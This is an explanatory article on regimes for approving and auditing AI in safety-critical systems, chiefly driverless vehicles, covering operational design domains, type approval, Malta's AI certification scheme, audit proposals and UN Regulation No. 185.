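# Advance approval and recorder-based audit of AI outputs in safety-critical systems

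## What do advance approval and recorder-based audit mean?

Advance approval and recorder-based audit are two ways of controlling an AI system whose mistakes can injure or kill people. In advance approval, an authority examines the system before it acts and sets the conditions in which it may operate. In recorder-based audit, the system keeps a record of what it did, and a body separate from its maker and operator examines that record afterwards, either routinely or after an accident. Some safety regimes combine the two, and those for automated road vehicles are the most developed. A UN vehicle forum voted for global rules of this kind in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One part of the package, draft UN Regulation No. 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of a United Nations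 (2026) notice dated 30 July.

These regimes apply to safety-critical systems. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report by the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental think tank, uses that term for systems that directly affect the public's safety, health and welfare, and whose failure could cause harm such as serious injury or death. Driving is a clear case, because a fault can hurt people who never chose to use the system. In 2018, a vehicle in an automated-driving trial struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road.

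### From camera image to braking command

An output is whatever an AI system passes on to the world or to another machine. For example, a driverless taxi is travelling down a city street at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead. Cameras and other sensors capture the scene. Perception software detects the pedestrian, estimates the distance and works out where the taxi is on its map. Prediction software estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. Planning software then chooses a path and a speed, in this case to stay in the lane and stop. Control software turns the plan into a command to the brakes, for instance to slow by 7 metres per second every second, and the brake hardware carries it out.

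The planned path and the braking command are outputs because other machinery acts on them. The label "pedestrian" is an intermediate result that stays inside the driving software, though an investigator may well want to see it later.

At 50 km/h the taxi covers almost 14 metres a second, and stopping it by braking at that rate takes about another 14 metres. The command therefore has to reach the brakes within roughly 1.2 seconds of the pedestrian's first step. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, sorts driving functions by timescale. Steering within a lane and braking for a sudden hazard work over milliseconds, while choosing a lane or overtaking works over seconds.

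### The four parts of a regime

A regime that combines advance approval with later audit has four parts: stated limits, approval, a record and independent review. The limits define where, when and how the system may act, precisely enough that someone can later tell whether it stayed within them. Approval is the decision to let the system act within those limits, based on evidence such as test results and the maker's own documents. The record shows what the system did and in what conditions. In independent review, a regulator, accident investigator or auditor who neither built nor runs the system examines that record.

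Stated limits, a recorder and outside access to its record are each much less useful without the others. If a taxi had a recorder but no stated limits, an investigator could describe its crash in detail but would have no basis for deciding whether it should have been on that road. Without a recorder, the operator's word might be the only evidence that the fleet kept to its limits. If only the maker could read the record, the public would have to rely on the maker to report bad news about its own product.

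### Approving a scope or approving each output

Scope approval permits a system to act without case-by-case consent as long as it stays within stated conditions. The taxi brakes for the pedestrian without asking anyone because the authority has already approved this system for this kind of street. A driving licence works similarly for people. The examiner tests the driver once and does not sit in the car afterwards. The licence sets a common standard for training and testing but, as ITF points out, does not guarantee safe driving. Traffic policing and liability law deal with what happens later.

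Output pre-approval is a check that an individual output, or a listed class of outputs, must pass before it takes effect. The checker may be a person or a second, simpler program. The EU regulation, as the European Commission adopted it in 2022, contains a small example of approval by a person. If the maker's safety concept includes an on-board operator, that operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes while stationary. A remote operator may do the same from outside the vehicle if it is safe, and neither operator drives. For example, the taxi may have stopped behind a broken-down lorry, where the only way round crosses the centre line. The software proposes the manoeuvre, a person looks at the scene and confirms it, and the software carries it out.

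The vehicle is stationary in that example, so there is no time pressure. With the pedestrian 30 metres ahead, the two seconds a person took to look at a screen and press a button would cause a collision that the vehicle could otherwise have avoided by stopping. Human confirmation therefore suits slow and unusual decisions, and any check on emergency braking has to be automatic. A regime can also combine the two forms of approval, by approving a broad scope for ordinary driving and requiring separate consent for a short list of manoeuvres.

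Both forms of approval rely on a record. Under scope approval, nobody outside the vehicle checks individual outputs as they happen, so the record is the main evidence that the system stayed within its limits. Under output pre-approval, the record has to show what the system proposed, who or what approved it, and whether the vehicle then did what was approved. Without those entries, nobody could later tell whether a manoeuvre had been confirmed.

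### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

Most rules for automated vehicles use terms from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its scale runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver supervises. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term automated driving system, or ADS, for Levels 3 to 5, where hardware and software perform the whole driving task while the system is engaged. A Level 3 system may still need a person to take over. If something fails at Level 4, or the vehicle is about to leave the conditions the system can handle, the system brings it to a "minimal risk condition", usually a safe stop, without a person's help. A Level 5 system would work wherever a typically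 skilled human could drive.

Those conditions, which include road types, speeds, weather, light and geography, make up the operational design domain (ODD). A regulator therefore learns little from the Level 4 label alone. SAE International observes that shuttles on fixed, fenced-off courses have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder technical problem. The maker defines the ODD and may draw it narrowly for commercial as well as technical reasons. The ODD describes the design, whereas the approved scope is a legal permission, which an authority could make smaller than the ODD.

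### Type approval and self-certification

Countries differ on who confirms that a vehicle meets the rules. Under type approval, an authority approves a vehicle type before anyone may sell or use it. The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency explains in *What is Vehicle Type Approval?* that a technical service can run the tests while an approval authority decides whether to grant approval. The maker must also have measures to keep later production consistent with the vehicles examined. The approval covers a recorded specification and, as the agency writes elsewhere, "only that specification".

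The United States uses self-certification, in which the maker declares that the vehicle complies with federal standards. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, does not certify vehicles but can test them afterwards. NHTSA (2020) restated its position that the test procedures in the standards are for the agency's own compliance checks. A maker may certify a vehicle whose design does not allow those tests, which matters for cars without pedals or a steering wheel.

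Two UN treaties reflect the split between type approval and self-certification. Parties to the 1958 Agreement, the treaty behind Regulation No. 185, recognise one another's approvals. The United States belongs to the 1998 Agreement. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in this agreement is expected to incorporate global regulations into its national system or give notice that it cannot. For audit, the two systems differ in timing. Under type approval, someone other than the maker examines the evidence before the vehicle reaches customers. Under self-certification, the regulator may not examine it closely until after a crash, which makes the quality of the record more important.

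### The aviation precedent

Civil aviation combined these parts long before anyone applied AI to driving. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines may carry passengers in it, and it requires airliners to carry flight recorders. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and issues recommendations, but it cannot impose them. The separation is useful because a crash can expose a mistake in the certification, and the FAA would be a poor judge of its own mistake.

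An aircraft's flight recorder keeps a second-by-second history of its systems and the pilots' actions, according to Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021). The article presented a proposal by the engineer Gregory Falco and an international group of co-authors to fit similar recorders to all kinds of autonomous systems, including robot lawnmowers. Falco said that failures of such machines usually led to "a lot of shoulder shrugs". The group relied on insurers, courts and customers to push companies into fitting recorders, rather than asking governments to make them compulsory as in aviation.

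Recorders are only part of what made the model work. ITF credits what happens after an accident: investigators publish recommendations, regulators and operators review them together, and safety information circulates across the whole industry. One airline's crash can then change how other airlines fly. If a maker of automated cars kept its crash data to itself, it would learn from its own accidents, but its competitors could learn the same lessons only by having similar accidents themselves.

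### Where AI strains the model

Aviation built its system around machines whose designers could say what each part should do. Engineers write the rules of a conventional brake controller line by line, and an examiner can compare those lines with the specification. A neural network instead learns its behaviour from examples. An expert with full access to its code may still be unable to explain a particular decision, and ITF notes that this may be true even of the network's designer. The methods that perform best on complex driving tasks tend to be the hardest to explain. ITF adds that such systems may respond differently to the same sensor input, so a successful test is weaker evidence of future behaviour than it would be for a mechanical part.

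The range of situations a system may face is also open-ended. Automated subways date from the 1960s, but tunnels and barriers protect them from most unexpected events. City streets lack that protection, and no set of training data or test scenarios covers everything that can happen on them. Makers may also tune their systems to pass the scenarios they know about, so ITF wants authorities to keep updating and randomising the scenarios.

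Mileage alone cannot easily show that an automated fleet is as safe as human drivers. ITF cites a rate of one death per 74 million miles of driving in the United States. By a standard statistical rule, a fleet would have to cover about 220 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its fatality rate was no worse than that. Even then, the comparison would seldom be fair, because early fleets use newer cars on a narrower range of roads than the average human driver does.

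A recorder may show what a system did without showing why. Suppose the driverless taxi brakes hard on an empty road and another car runs into the back of it. The recorder may accurately show the time, speed and strength of the braking, but not whether the software misclassified a shadow as a pedestrian. Airline pilots talk to each other, so the cockpit voice recorder often preserves some of their reasoning. A driverless car has no equivalent, and how much an investigator can reconstruct depends on whether the recorder kept the sensor data as well as the braking command.

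ITF accepts that the reason for a harmful decision may sometimes be impossible to discover. It suggests that authorities should stop basing their assessments mainly on explainability and treat it as one part of a wider system of accountability, in which people can quickly identify and correct harmful outcomes. Comprehensive reporting of safety incidents would be the first step. This is probably the best fallback available, but without knowing why the taxi braked, nobody can be certain that a software fix has removed the cause.

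### The taxi's approved limits

The taxi is a Level 4 vehicle whose scope approval allows it to drive only on roads in its stored map, at no more than 80 km/h, and not in snow. Within those limits, it may steer, brake, change lanes and pick up passengers without further approval. If snow begins during a trip, the ADS must bring the taxi to a minimal risk condition, for example by pulling over and stopping.

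Some of these limits are easier to check than others. The taxi already measures its speed, and comparing its position with the map shows whether it was on a permitted road. Snow is harder to check because the approval has to specify whether a few flakes count or only snow lying on the road, and the taxi has to detect either with its own sensors, perhaps with help from a weather service. If the perception software misses the snow, the taxi will keep driving outside its approval, and its log may show clear weather for the whole trip.

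## What complete regimes have been proposed or tried?

Someone has to write limits like the taxi's, gather evidence that the taxi kept to them, and judge that evidence. Two published designs assign all three tasks. One is a 2021 proposal for independent audits, and the other is a certification scheme that Malta adopted in 2019. Both apply to AI systems in general, not only to vehicles. Two proposals from 2017 would instead license AI systems much as governments license drugs.

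### An audit modelled on company accounts

*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (2021), by Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, sets out the full audit proposal, including the plan to put black boxes in robots that Stanford HAI reported. Its 20 authors include a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, two NASA researchers and an employee of the reinsurer Swiss Re. The paper covers systems that analyse data, make a decision and act on it automatically, mainly where lives depend on the result. Falco and colleagues argued that existing AI ethics principles give engineers little help in designing a system, even though 73 of the 84 sets in one survey called for transparency and 68 for justice and fairness.

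The proposal requires the developer to assess the risks before the system goes into use. The system must also keep an audit trail and follow the rules of the place where it operates. An independent auditor checks all three requirements.

In the risk assessment, the developer lists what could go wrong, whom it could hurt and what the company has done about it. The list has to cover people who never chose to use the system, such as pedestrians, because developers can easily overlook them. Existing standards rank risks by the likelihood and severity of each harm, which can help decide how much human oversight a system needs. Engineers can prove mathematically that some well-understood features are safe. Where nobody can list every situation the system might meet, the paper recommends other methods, such as stress tests. For the taxi, an assessment might name undetected snow as a risk, propose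 a weather service as one remedy and include the results of tests in sleet.

The audit trail works like an aircraft's flight recorder. Two of its proposers had already developed this idea for robots as the "ethical black box". The trail records what the system did and the surrounding circumstances, for near misses as well as accidents. Each industry would decide what to record based on its own risks. A medical device, for example, would log every keypress with the time and the sensor readings.

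Falco and colleagues want disclosure of anonymised data to be mandatory, so that independent researchers can study it. This goes further than aviation, where disclosure of individual incident reports is voluntary and the public sees only as much analysis of the combined data as an aviation safety team approves.

Adherence means following local and sector rules. A robot in an assisted-living home, for instance, must satisfy its city's privacy requirements and the rules for healthcare. If an audit raises doubts about whether a system complied, an oversight board decides. Each country would have one board per industry, and regions could add their own chapters. A Nevada chapter, for example, could add to the national vehicle board's requirements. The paper also describes a stricter option, in which the local communications network enforces the rules on every system connected to it. That network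 would have to withstand attacks.

The model for the audit is company accounting. When the United States introduced its generally accepted accounting principles in 1973, the financial regulator made listed companies adopt them in less than 18 months. People now mostly trust audited accounts without seeing a company's books. An auditor of AI would likewise work through a list of rules drawn from existing laws, guidelines and good practice. The auditor would rate the system as either compliant or non-compliant with each rule, and the maker would not have to publish its trade secrets.

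The taxi's speed limit is easy to turn into a pass-or-fail rule. To turn "recognises snow reliably" into one, someone must choose a test and a pass mark, and the auditor can then vouch only for performance on that test. Rules about procedures are easier to write, such as whether the maker has a process for reviewing incidents. But if an audit consisted mostly of those, a badly designed taxi could pass because its maker had good paperwork.

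### Insurers, courts and agencies

No authority issues a permit under this proposal. Pressure to submit to an audit would come from insurers, courts and government agencies.

An insurer could refuse to cover a taxi fleet that lacked a risk assessment and continuous logs, which for many companies would amount to refusing approval. Insurers also need the logs themselves to determine who caused an accident before they can settle who pays. Falco and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that crashes after a local garage disturbs its sensors while repairing a flat tyre. To attribute the loss, the insurer needs a record of everyone who has worked on the car.

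Insurers can hardly enforce the audit until someone else has written its rules, though. According to the paper, they have no standard expectations of automated systems because nobody has set baseline requirements.

Courts would act after an injury. To decide whether a company was negligent, a court must determine what a careful company would have done, and that standard might come to include independent audits. The standard can change with the technology. A court might at first expect a "guardian driver" in the front seat, and later accept other precautions such as up-to-date training data. Companies will also try to shift liability to others. In medicine, a doctrine of "competent human intervention" has shifted it from device makers to the professionals who use the devices, and a taxi company might argue that its remote operators are similarly liable. The authors suggest an alternative like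 workers' compensation, which would pay victims without proof of fault and give companies less reason to hide their mistakes.

Government agencies have the strongest powers, since they can fine a company or shut it down. The Stanford HAI article gives them a small role in the plan, but the paper devotes a section to them. While regulators are still learning about the risks, Falco and colleagues would favor incentives, such as tax benefits for audited companies, over compulsion.

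### Gaps the authors concede

Falco and colleagues describe the auditor as a "liability shield" for society, but they concede that AI auditors are not legally liable for falsifying information or misrepresenting a system's safety. Until that changes, an auditor mainly risks its reputation, which would suffer only after an audited system had failed. This is a weak deterrent if the auditor depends on the company it audits for its fee. They suggest licensing auditors, so that a professional body or an agency could fine them or bar them from practice. Financial auditors already faced such penalties when Enron collapsed in 2001, so licensing would probably reduce false audits without ending them.

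The oversight boards would be expensive because each needs people who understand both its industry and machine learning, and the plan calls for one board per sector in every country, plus the local chapters. The authors acknowledge this cost and think the benefits of many small, agile regulators outweigh it in the long run, but they don't estimate either.

For an accident investigator, the lack of standards is the most serious gap. In 2021, there was no standard recorder specification for robots that work among people, and no established procedure for investigating their accidents. Falco and colleagues think both are necessary, along with trusted investigation agencies, before people can trust automated systems as they trust aviation. They also want a "building code" of minimum specifications for automated systems, but leave its development to future research. An auditor would therefore have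 lacked several of the documents needed to judge a system.

### Malta's certification scheme

Malta avoided the problem of many boards by creating a single technology regulator for all sectors, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority. The authority began with blockchains, the shared digital ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, and then turned to AI. In October 2019 it published its *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* for consultation, announcing the world's first national certification programme for AI. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) describes the scheme in the most detail. Its authors include the authority's chairperson, chief executive and chief regulatory officer, along with two staff of the accountancy firm KPMG, so the paper is better evidence of how the scheme was meant to work than of how well it worked.

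Certification was voluntary unless another authority required it. Ellul and colleagues argue that the law should regulate activities rather than AI itself. In their view, discrimination in insurance is equally wrong whether a person or a program is responsible, while software that learns someone's sleeping pattern to save energy at home may need no regulation. Malta's financial regulator had made the authority's audits compulsory for cryptocurrency operations, and the health authority had required one for the national Covid-19 tracing app. The paper mentions the possibility that the transport authority could do the same for driverless cars.

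An applicant first submitted a blueprint describing what the system did, how it worked, its operating limits and how the maker controlled its risks. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority reviewed the blueprint, checked that the people behind the company were of good repute and issued a letter of intent. The applicant then chose a systems auditor from a public register. The auditor had to be independent of the system and its operator, and its team had to include specialists in IT audit, cybersecurity and AI. Applicants had few auditors to choose from. Fact Technologies was only the fifth on the register when the authority announced the company's approval.

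There were two types of audit:

- A Type 1 audit normally came first and examined whether the system functioned correctly. The auditor mainly reviewed the code to see whether it matched the blueprint.
- A Type 2 audit came later. It used live data and the system's operating history to check that the earlier assurances still held.

The authority read the auditor's report and decided whether to issue a certificate, which lasted two years. The operator needed another audit to renew the certificate or whenever the system changed materially. The blueprint included a plain-English description for users, and if the system later behaved differently, the description prevailed in law. If the description had said the taxi did not drive in snow, the company could not have defended a trip through a snowstorm by pointing to the taxi's code.

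Ellul and colleagues acknowledge that code may not reveal what an AI system has learnt. An auditor could read every line of the taxi's perception software and still not know whether it recognises snow. Partly for that reason, the scheme also required safeguards that worked while the system was running.

### Safeguards during operation

The main safeguard was the "harness", a form of runtime monitor, which is a simpler component that checks an AI system's outputs during operation and can replace them with a safe fallback. Malta's harness compared inputs and outputs with the boundaries in the blueprint, handled any anomaly as disclosed there, and reported it for logging. In the taxi, it could catch a planned speed of 90 km/h and reduce it to 80. If it depended on the same cameras as the taxi's AI system, it could not detect snow that they had missed. Applicants could omit the harness if they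 justified this in the blueprint and described another way to monitor and contain the system.

The recorder, called the "forensic node", had to save inputs, outputs and any data that could help explain how one led to the other, in real time and in secure storage. It was separate from the harness, so a fault in one would not necessarily disable the other. Auditors could use its data to check whether controls had worked, and the authority could use it to check legal compliance. The node had to record "all relevant information" about the system's behaviour. Ellul and colleagues describe the definition as very open, which let it fit many kinds of software. However, the maker and the auditor of a taxi with several cameras could easily disagree about how much video was relevant.

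Every certified system also needed a technical administrator, a person or firm able to intervene when an authority or the law required it. If a system that kept learning had begun to discriminate, for example, the administrator had to be able to halt it and restore an older version, so the operator had to save copies regularly. The administrator was also supposed to limit losses or reverse them where necessary. These measures work better for lending software than for vehicles, because a taxi fleet has to pull over safely before anyone can switch it off, and nobody can reverse an injury.

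### What became of the scheme

It is unclear how many AI systems Malta certified. The authority's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) lists research grants, scholarships and laptops for low-income households among its highlights, but no AI certificates. Its *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025 gives no total either. Without a count of certificates, it is hard to judge whether the audits of live data ever found a problem.

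Companies had some reason not to seek certification. The news site Lovin Malta reported a fee of €40,000 for certifying blockchain software, with renewal after two years. Companies also faced no penalty for going without a certificate. The authority's chief executive, Kenneth Brincat, told Camilleri Clarke in *Malta at the forefront of technology certification* that it could not impose fines because certification was voluntary. He also said that more and more businesses were asking for it, but gave no figures.

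The original scheme appears to have ended. OECD's *AI Certification Programme* (2025), an entry in a database of national AI policies, lists it as inactive and complete. The authority's 2025 report describes its voluntary blockchain certification as "now replaced" by a broader system, the Technology Assessment Recognition Framework. The government's guide, *The Technology Assessment Recognition Framework (TARF)*, describes four levels: self-assessment, a supervised test programme known as a sandbox, a technology review and full technology assurance. Only the highest level leads to certification. Parts of the original scheme remain, as the authority's *Recognitions* page still offers registration to systems auditors and technical administrators.

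Recognition at the lower levels covers much less. In April 2026 the authority issued a *Mark of Credit* (2026) to the environment ministry for a utilities AI pilot that had completed the sandbox. The assessment covered data privacy and security, change management, organisational structures and alignment with Malta's ethical framework. The certificate is valid for a year and states that it is not a licence or an approval to operate. A taxi company could use the same certificate to show that it had a process for managing software changes, but not to show how its taxis drive in snow.

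Malta has since moved towards compulsory rules. In 2025 it made the authority its lead regulator under the EU's AI Act, and national legislation provides for enforcement powers and penalties.

### Licensing AI like a drug

A voluntary scheme can miss the companies that most need inspection. Andrew Tutt, an American lawyer, proposed a compulsory one in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown in trials that it is safe and effective. Tutt wanted a federal agency with similar powers over algorithms. It would sort them into classes by design, complexity and potential for harm, and could keep the dangerous ones off the market until they passed trials. It could also demand disclosures and restrict how people used an approved algorithm. The taxi's ban on driving in snow, for example, would become a condition of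 its licence. Tutt argued that lawsuits and criminal law alone could not deal adequately with algorithms.

One objection concerns the agency's remit. Ellul and colleagues raise it against a similar proposal for a specialist AI regulator. A narrow legal definition of AI would let similar software escape the rules, while a broad one would make the regulator deal with vast amounts of harmless software. Tutt's classes would help with the harmless software, but someone would still have to assign each program to a class.

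The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. An approved pill has the same composition as the one tested in the trial, while a maker can change a taxi's software overnight. Drug trials can often measure a benefit in a few thousand patients, but fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles without a death to show it was no worse than human drivers. The agency would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as simulations and near misses. If it waited for stronger evidence and the taxi was safer than human drivers, people would die in crashes that earlier approval could have prevented.

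David Danks, who later joined Falco's group, and Alex John London borrowed a different feature of drug regulation, its stages. *Regulating Autonomous Systems* (2017) argued that conventional safety standards test a product under specified conditions, whereas an autonomous system is useful because it can handle conditions that nobody specified. Danks and London proposed that regulators approve such systems gradually, starting with simulations, then allowing limited real-world use under close monitoring, and widening the permission as evidence accumulated. The taxi might begin on a few dry streets at 40 km/h, later be allowed across the whole map at 80 km/h, and only then apply to drive in snow.

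Staged approval suits driving better than a single decision does, because the regulator can discover a problem while the fleet is still small. But pedestrians near an experimental taxi have not agreed to take part, as volunteers in a drug trial have. Experience at one stage may also reveal little about the next, since a million trips on dry roads are poor evidence of how the taxi handles ice. And if the company chooses which incidents to report, the regulator may widen the permission based on a sample that makes the taxi look safer than it is. Staged approval therefore depends on a complete record as much as an audit does.

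### The designs compared

| Design | What it approves | What it records | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit (Falco and colleagues) | No permit; an auditor checks the risk assessment against pass-or-fail rules | The system's actions and their circumstances, including near misses | An independent auditor, with a sector board to settle doubtful cases |
| Malta's certification scheme (Ellul and colleagues) | The system described in the blueprint, for two years | Inputs, outputs and data that help to explain them | An approved auditor, who reports to the authority at renewal and after material changes |
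| Drug-style licensing (Tutt) | Dangerous classes of algorithm, with limits on their use | Trial results and any disclosures the agency requires | A federal agency, mainly before sale |
| Staged approval (Danks and London) | Each wider set of operating conditions | Performance in simulation and in monitored use | The regulator, before it widens the permission |

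## How does an authority approve a self-driving system for a defined scope?

Danks and London left regulators to decide what evidence each wider permission should require. The UN's vehicle forum has now set out a procedure for road vehicles. On 24 June 2026 it voted for UN Regulation No. 185, meant for countries that use type approval, and for Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, which adapts much the same requirements for self-certifying countries. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making.

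Sections 6 and 7 of Regulation No. 185 contain the requirements, and section 8 covers the authority's assessment of them. The section numbers for the driving requirements are two lower in the GTR, so paragraph 6.1.2.1 of the regulation corresponds to paragraph 4.1.2.1 of the GTR.

### Describing the limits

The maker first defines the exact operational design domain (ODD). *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*, from All About Industries, explains that the system may be active only within this domain.

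The maker has to choose a measurable threshold for the taxi's ban on driving in snow, such as snow hiding the lane markings. A cautious threshold would strand passengers when the roads are merely wet, while a lenient one would let the taxi drive on slush.

The maker also has to explain what the taxi does when it reaches a limit. The UN texts call the result a "mitigated risk condition", their version of SAE's minimal risk condition. Paragraph 5.3.1.14 of the GTR covers the states the vehicle may end up in. A list of working papers compiled by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) includes a Canadian proposal to add stopped in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking spot as examples. Where the taxi stops can affect safety. If snow starts on an 80 km/h road with no shoulder, stopping in the lane at once may be more dangerous than driving slowly to the next side street, even though that means another minute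 of driving in snow.

### Auditing the maker

The authority examines the company as well as the vehicle. Regulation No. 185 requires an audit of the maker's safety management system, meaning its documented processes for finding and controlling risks over the product's life. Paragraph 8.1.5.1, on the safety policy behind that system, covers the policy's principles and objectives, the risks of automated driving throughout the life cycle, the company's structure and how it involves its staff in safety. An auditor of the taxi company might pick one report, such as a test driver's note that the cameras had missed sleet, and find out who read it, what they decided and whether anyone checked the fix.

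How demanding such an audit is depends on what counts as evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the experts drafting guidance on the two texts discussed proposals in July 2026 to narrow parts of it. One proposal would replace the expectation that a company actively develop its staff's competence with an expectation that it only have up-to-date training plans. Another would remove the word "effective" from a passage on communication channels. Auditors can check more consistently whether a plan exists than whether it works, but a company with an up-to-date training plan can still have badly trained staff.

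### Arguing that the vehicle is safe

The safety case applies all this to a particular vehicle. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The argument breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one.

Suppose the taxi's maker claims that its vehicles do not carry passengers through snow. That is true only if the taxi recognises snow early enough and then finds a safe place to stop. To show that it recognises snow, the maker might offer camera recordings of hundreds of snowfalls, with the software's classification of each. The assessor looks for gaps in this evidence. If all the recordings were made in daytime, the evidence does not cover snow at night, and the maker has to collect more or accept a narrower ODD.

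Approving a system for a defined scope is harder when a single neural network does everything from reading the camera image to choosing the path, because the maker has no separate snow detector to test. Japan raised such "end-to-end" systems with the UN working group in October 2026. It said that their decisions are hard to inspect, that their behaviour is difficult to reproduce, and that they create problems for accident investigators. It proposed that the group identify the issues before amending any provisions.

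Evidence comes from simulations, test tracks and public roads. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that no single method is enough. A simulation can send a pedestrian into the taxi's path 10,000 times at slightly different speeds or angles, but its results are only as accurate as its model of the brakes, the cameras and the pedestrian. On a track, the maker can repeat some of those runs with a real taxi and a dummy. If the real taxi needs 17 metres to stop on a wet surface and the simulated one needs 14, the simulation's other results are suspect too. The regulations therefore require makers to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. Public roads add situations that nobody scripted, although dangerous ones are rare.

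The list of behaviours that a system may encounter is long. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that Annex 5 describes animal behaviour as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists. In May 2026, Sentient Futures asked the experts to also define animals as road users. Some experts wondered whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

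A collision during testing need not end the application. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises SAE International's proposal for applying paragraph 6.1.2.1, which concerns the duty not to cause collisions. The manufacturer would analyse the root cause of any collision during its tests. If the ADS had contributed, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how the final version dealt with the cause.

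### The authority's decision

If the evidence satisfies the authority, it approves the vehicle type for the stated conditions, and other parties to the 1958 Agreement recognise the approval. They therefore rely heavily on one authority's judgement. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether paragraph 17, which concerns the competence an authority must have, also applied to authorities that only receive another country's approval. Britain explained that it did not, according to the session report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces. A country without experts in automated driving can therefore rely on one that has them, but a maker may apply to whichever competent authority is least demanding.

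Authorities may also interpret the same text differently. In September 2026 Britain listed requirements in sections 6 and 7 that lack a matching assessment in section 8, as well as assessments that match no requirement. The guidance document should help make decisions more uniform, but the forum will not vote on it until March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

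### The competent and careful driver

An ADS must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The regulations do not specify how quickly this driver reacts or how far ahead they look. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that treats the driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they interpret and apply this concept, and could combine several approaches, with none presumed better than the others.

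Whether a system passes can depend on the interpretation. When the pedestrian steps off the kerb, the taxi is 30 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h. A driver who reacts in one second would cover 14 metres before braking and another 14 while braking at 7 metres per second squared, stopping 2 metres short. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would hit the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. Both reaction times are plausible for a careful person. A third driver might have noticed the pedestrian waiting at the kerb and slowed to 40 km/h beforehand. If the maker uses the driver who reacts slowest as its benchmark, it can argue that a taxi that hits the pedestrian at 25 km/h is safe enough.

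Britain debated the wording of its safety standard before it legislated. The Scottish Law Commission, working with its counterpart for England and Wales, set out three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Some respondents thought all three were too low. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a system could be safer than average and still drive worse than a careful person. But statisticians can calculate an average from accident records, whereas nobody keeps separate records for careful drivers.

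### Why there are few fixed pass marks

An earlier UN rule, Regulation No. 157 from 2020, relied more on fixed numerical limits. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods while a driver remains available to take over, so the driverless taxi could not qualify. UNECE, the UN body that hosts the vehicle forum, called it the "first regulatory step" for automated driving in traffic. The regulation applied only to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic, and its original speed limit was 60 km/h.

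On such roads, experts could write down the main dangers and attach numbers to them. One danger is a slower car cutting in. The 2020 text required the system to avoid a collision if, when the other car entered the lane, the time to collision was more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. Braking at 6 metres per second squared uses up v²/(2 × 6) metres of the gap, and dividing that distance by v converts it into seconds. The remaining 0.35 seconds allows for delay before the brakes act. At a closing speed of 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, the result is about 1.2 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 12 metres. If the gap was larger and the other car's movement had been visible for long enough, a collision meant failure.

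Nobody could write a formula like this for everything that happens on a city street, such as a child running out between parked cars or a police officer waving the taxi through a red light. Makers can also tune their systems to known tests, as ITF warned. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the new texts therefore rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

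A safety case makes approval more flexible but less predictable. Under Regulation No. 157, an engineer could calculate whether a cut-in test would count as a failure. With a safety case, the maker cannot be sure it has done enough until the authority agrees, and another authority might have disagreed. How much testing should be enough is still an open question.

### Legal status

As of December 2026, Regulation No. 185 does not yet bind anyone. The six-month objection period under the United Nations notice of 30 July runs until 30 January 2027. Unless enough parties object to block it, the regulation will enter into force on the day of its adoption. It will not apply in countries that have objected or have said they will not begin applying it then. UN News had expected the new rules to take effect about a month after the June vote, but under the notice, Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect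 that early.

According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the forum's vote formally establishes a GTR, but manufacturers, by contrast, have no new duties under it until their own country incorporates it. The experts have begun a second phase of work on both texts, with draft amendments due by January 2029.

### The European Union

The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 already provides a binding EU procedure for type approval of fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, drive between fixed points or park themselves in a prepared car park. The taxi's maker would apply for approval with the mapped streets as the predefined area. The version adopted in 2022 also suggested an indicative safety target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. For a taxi that averages 30 km/h, this is one death in 300 million kilometres. The maker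 could use this target in its risk analysis, but no maker could demonstrate it on the road before approval.

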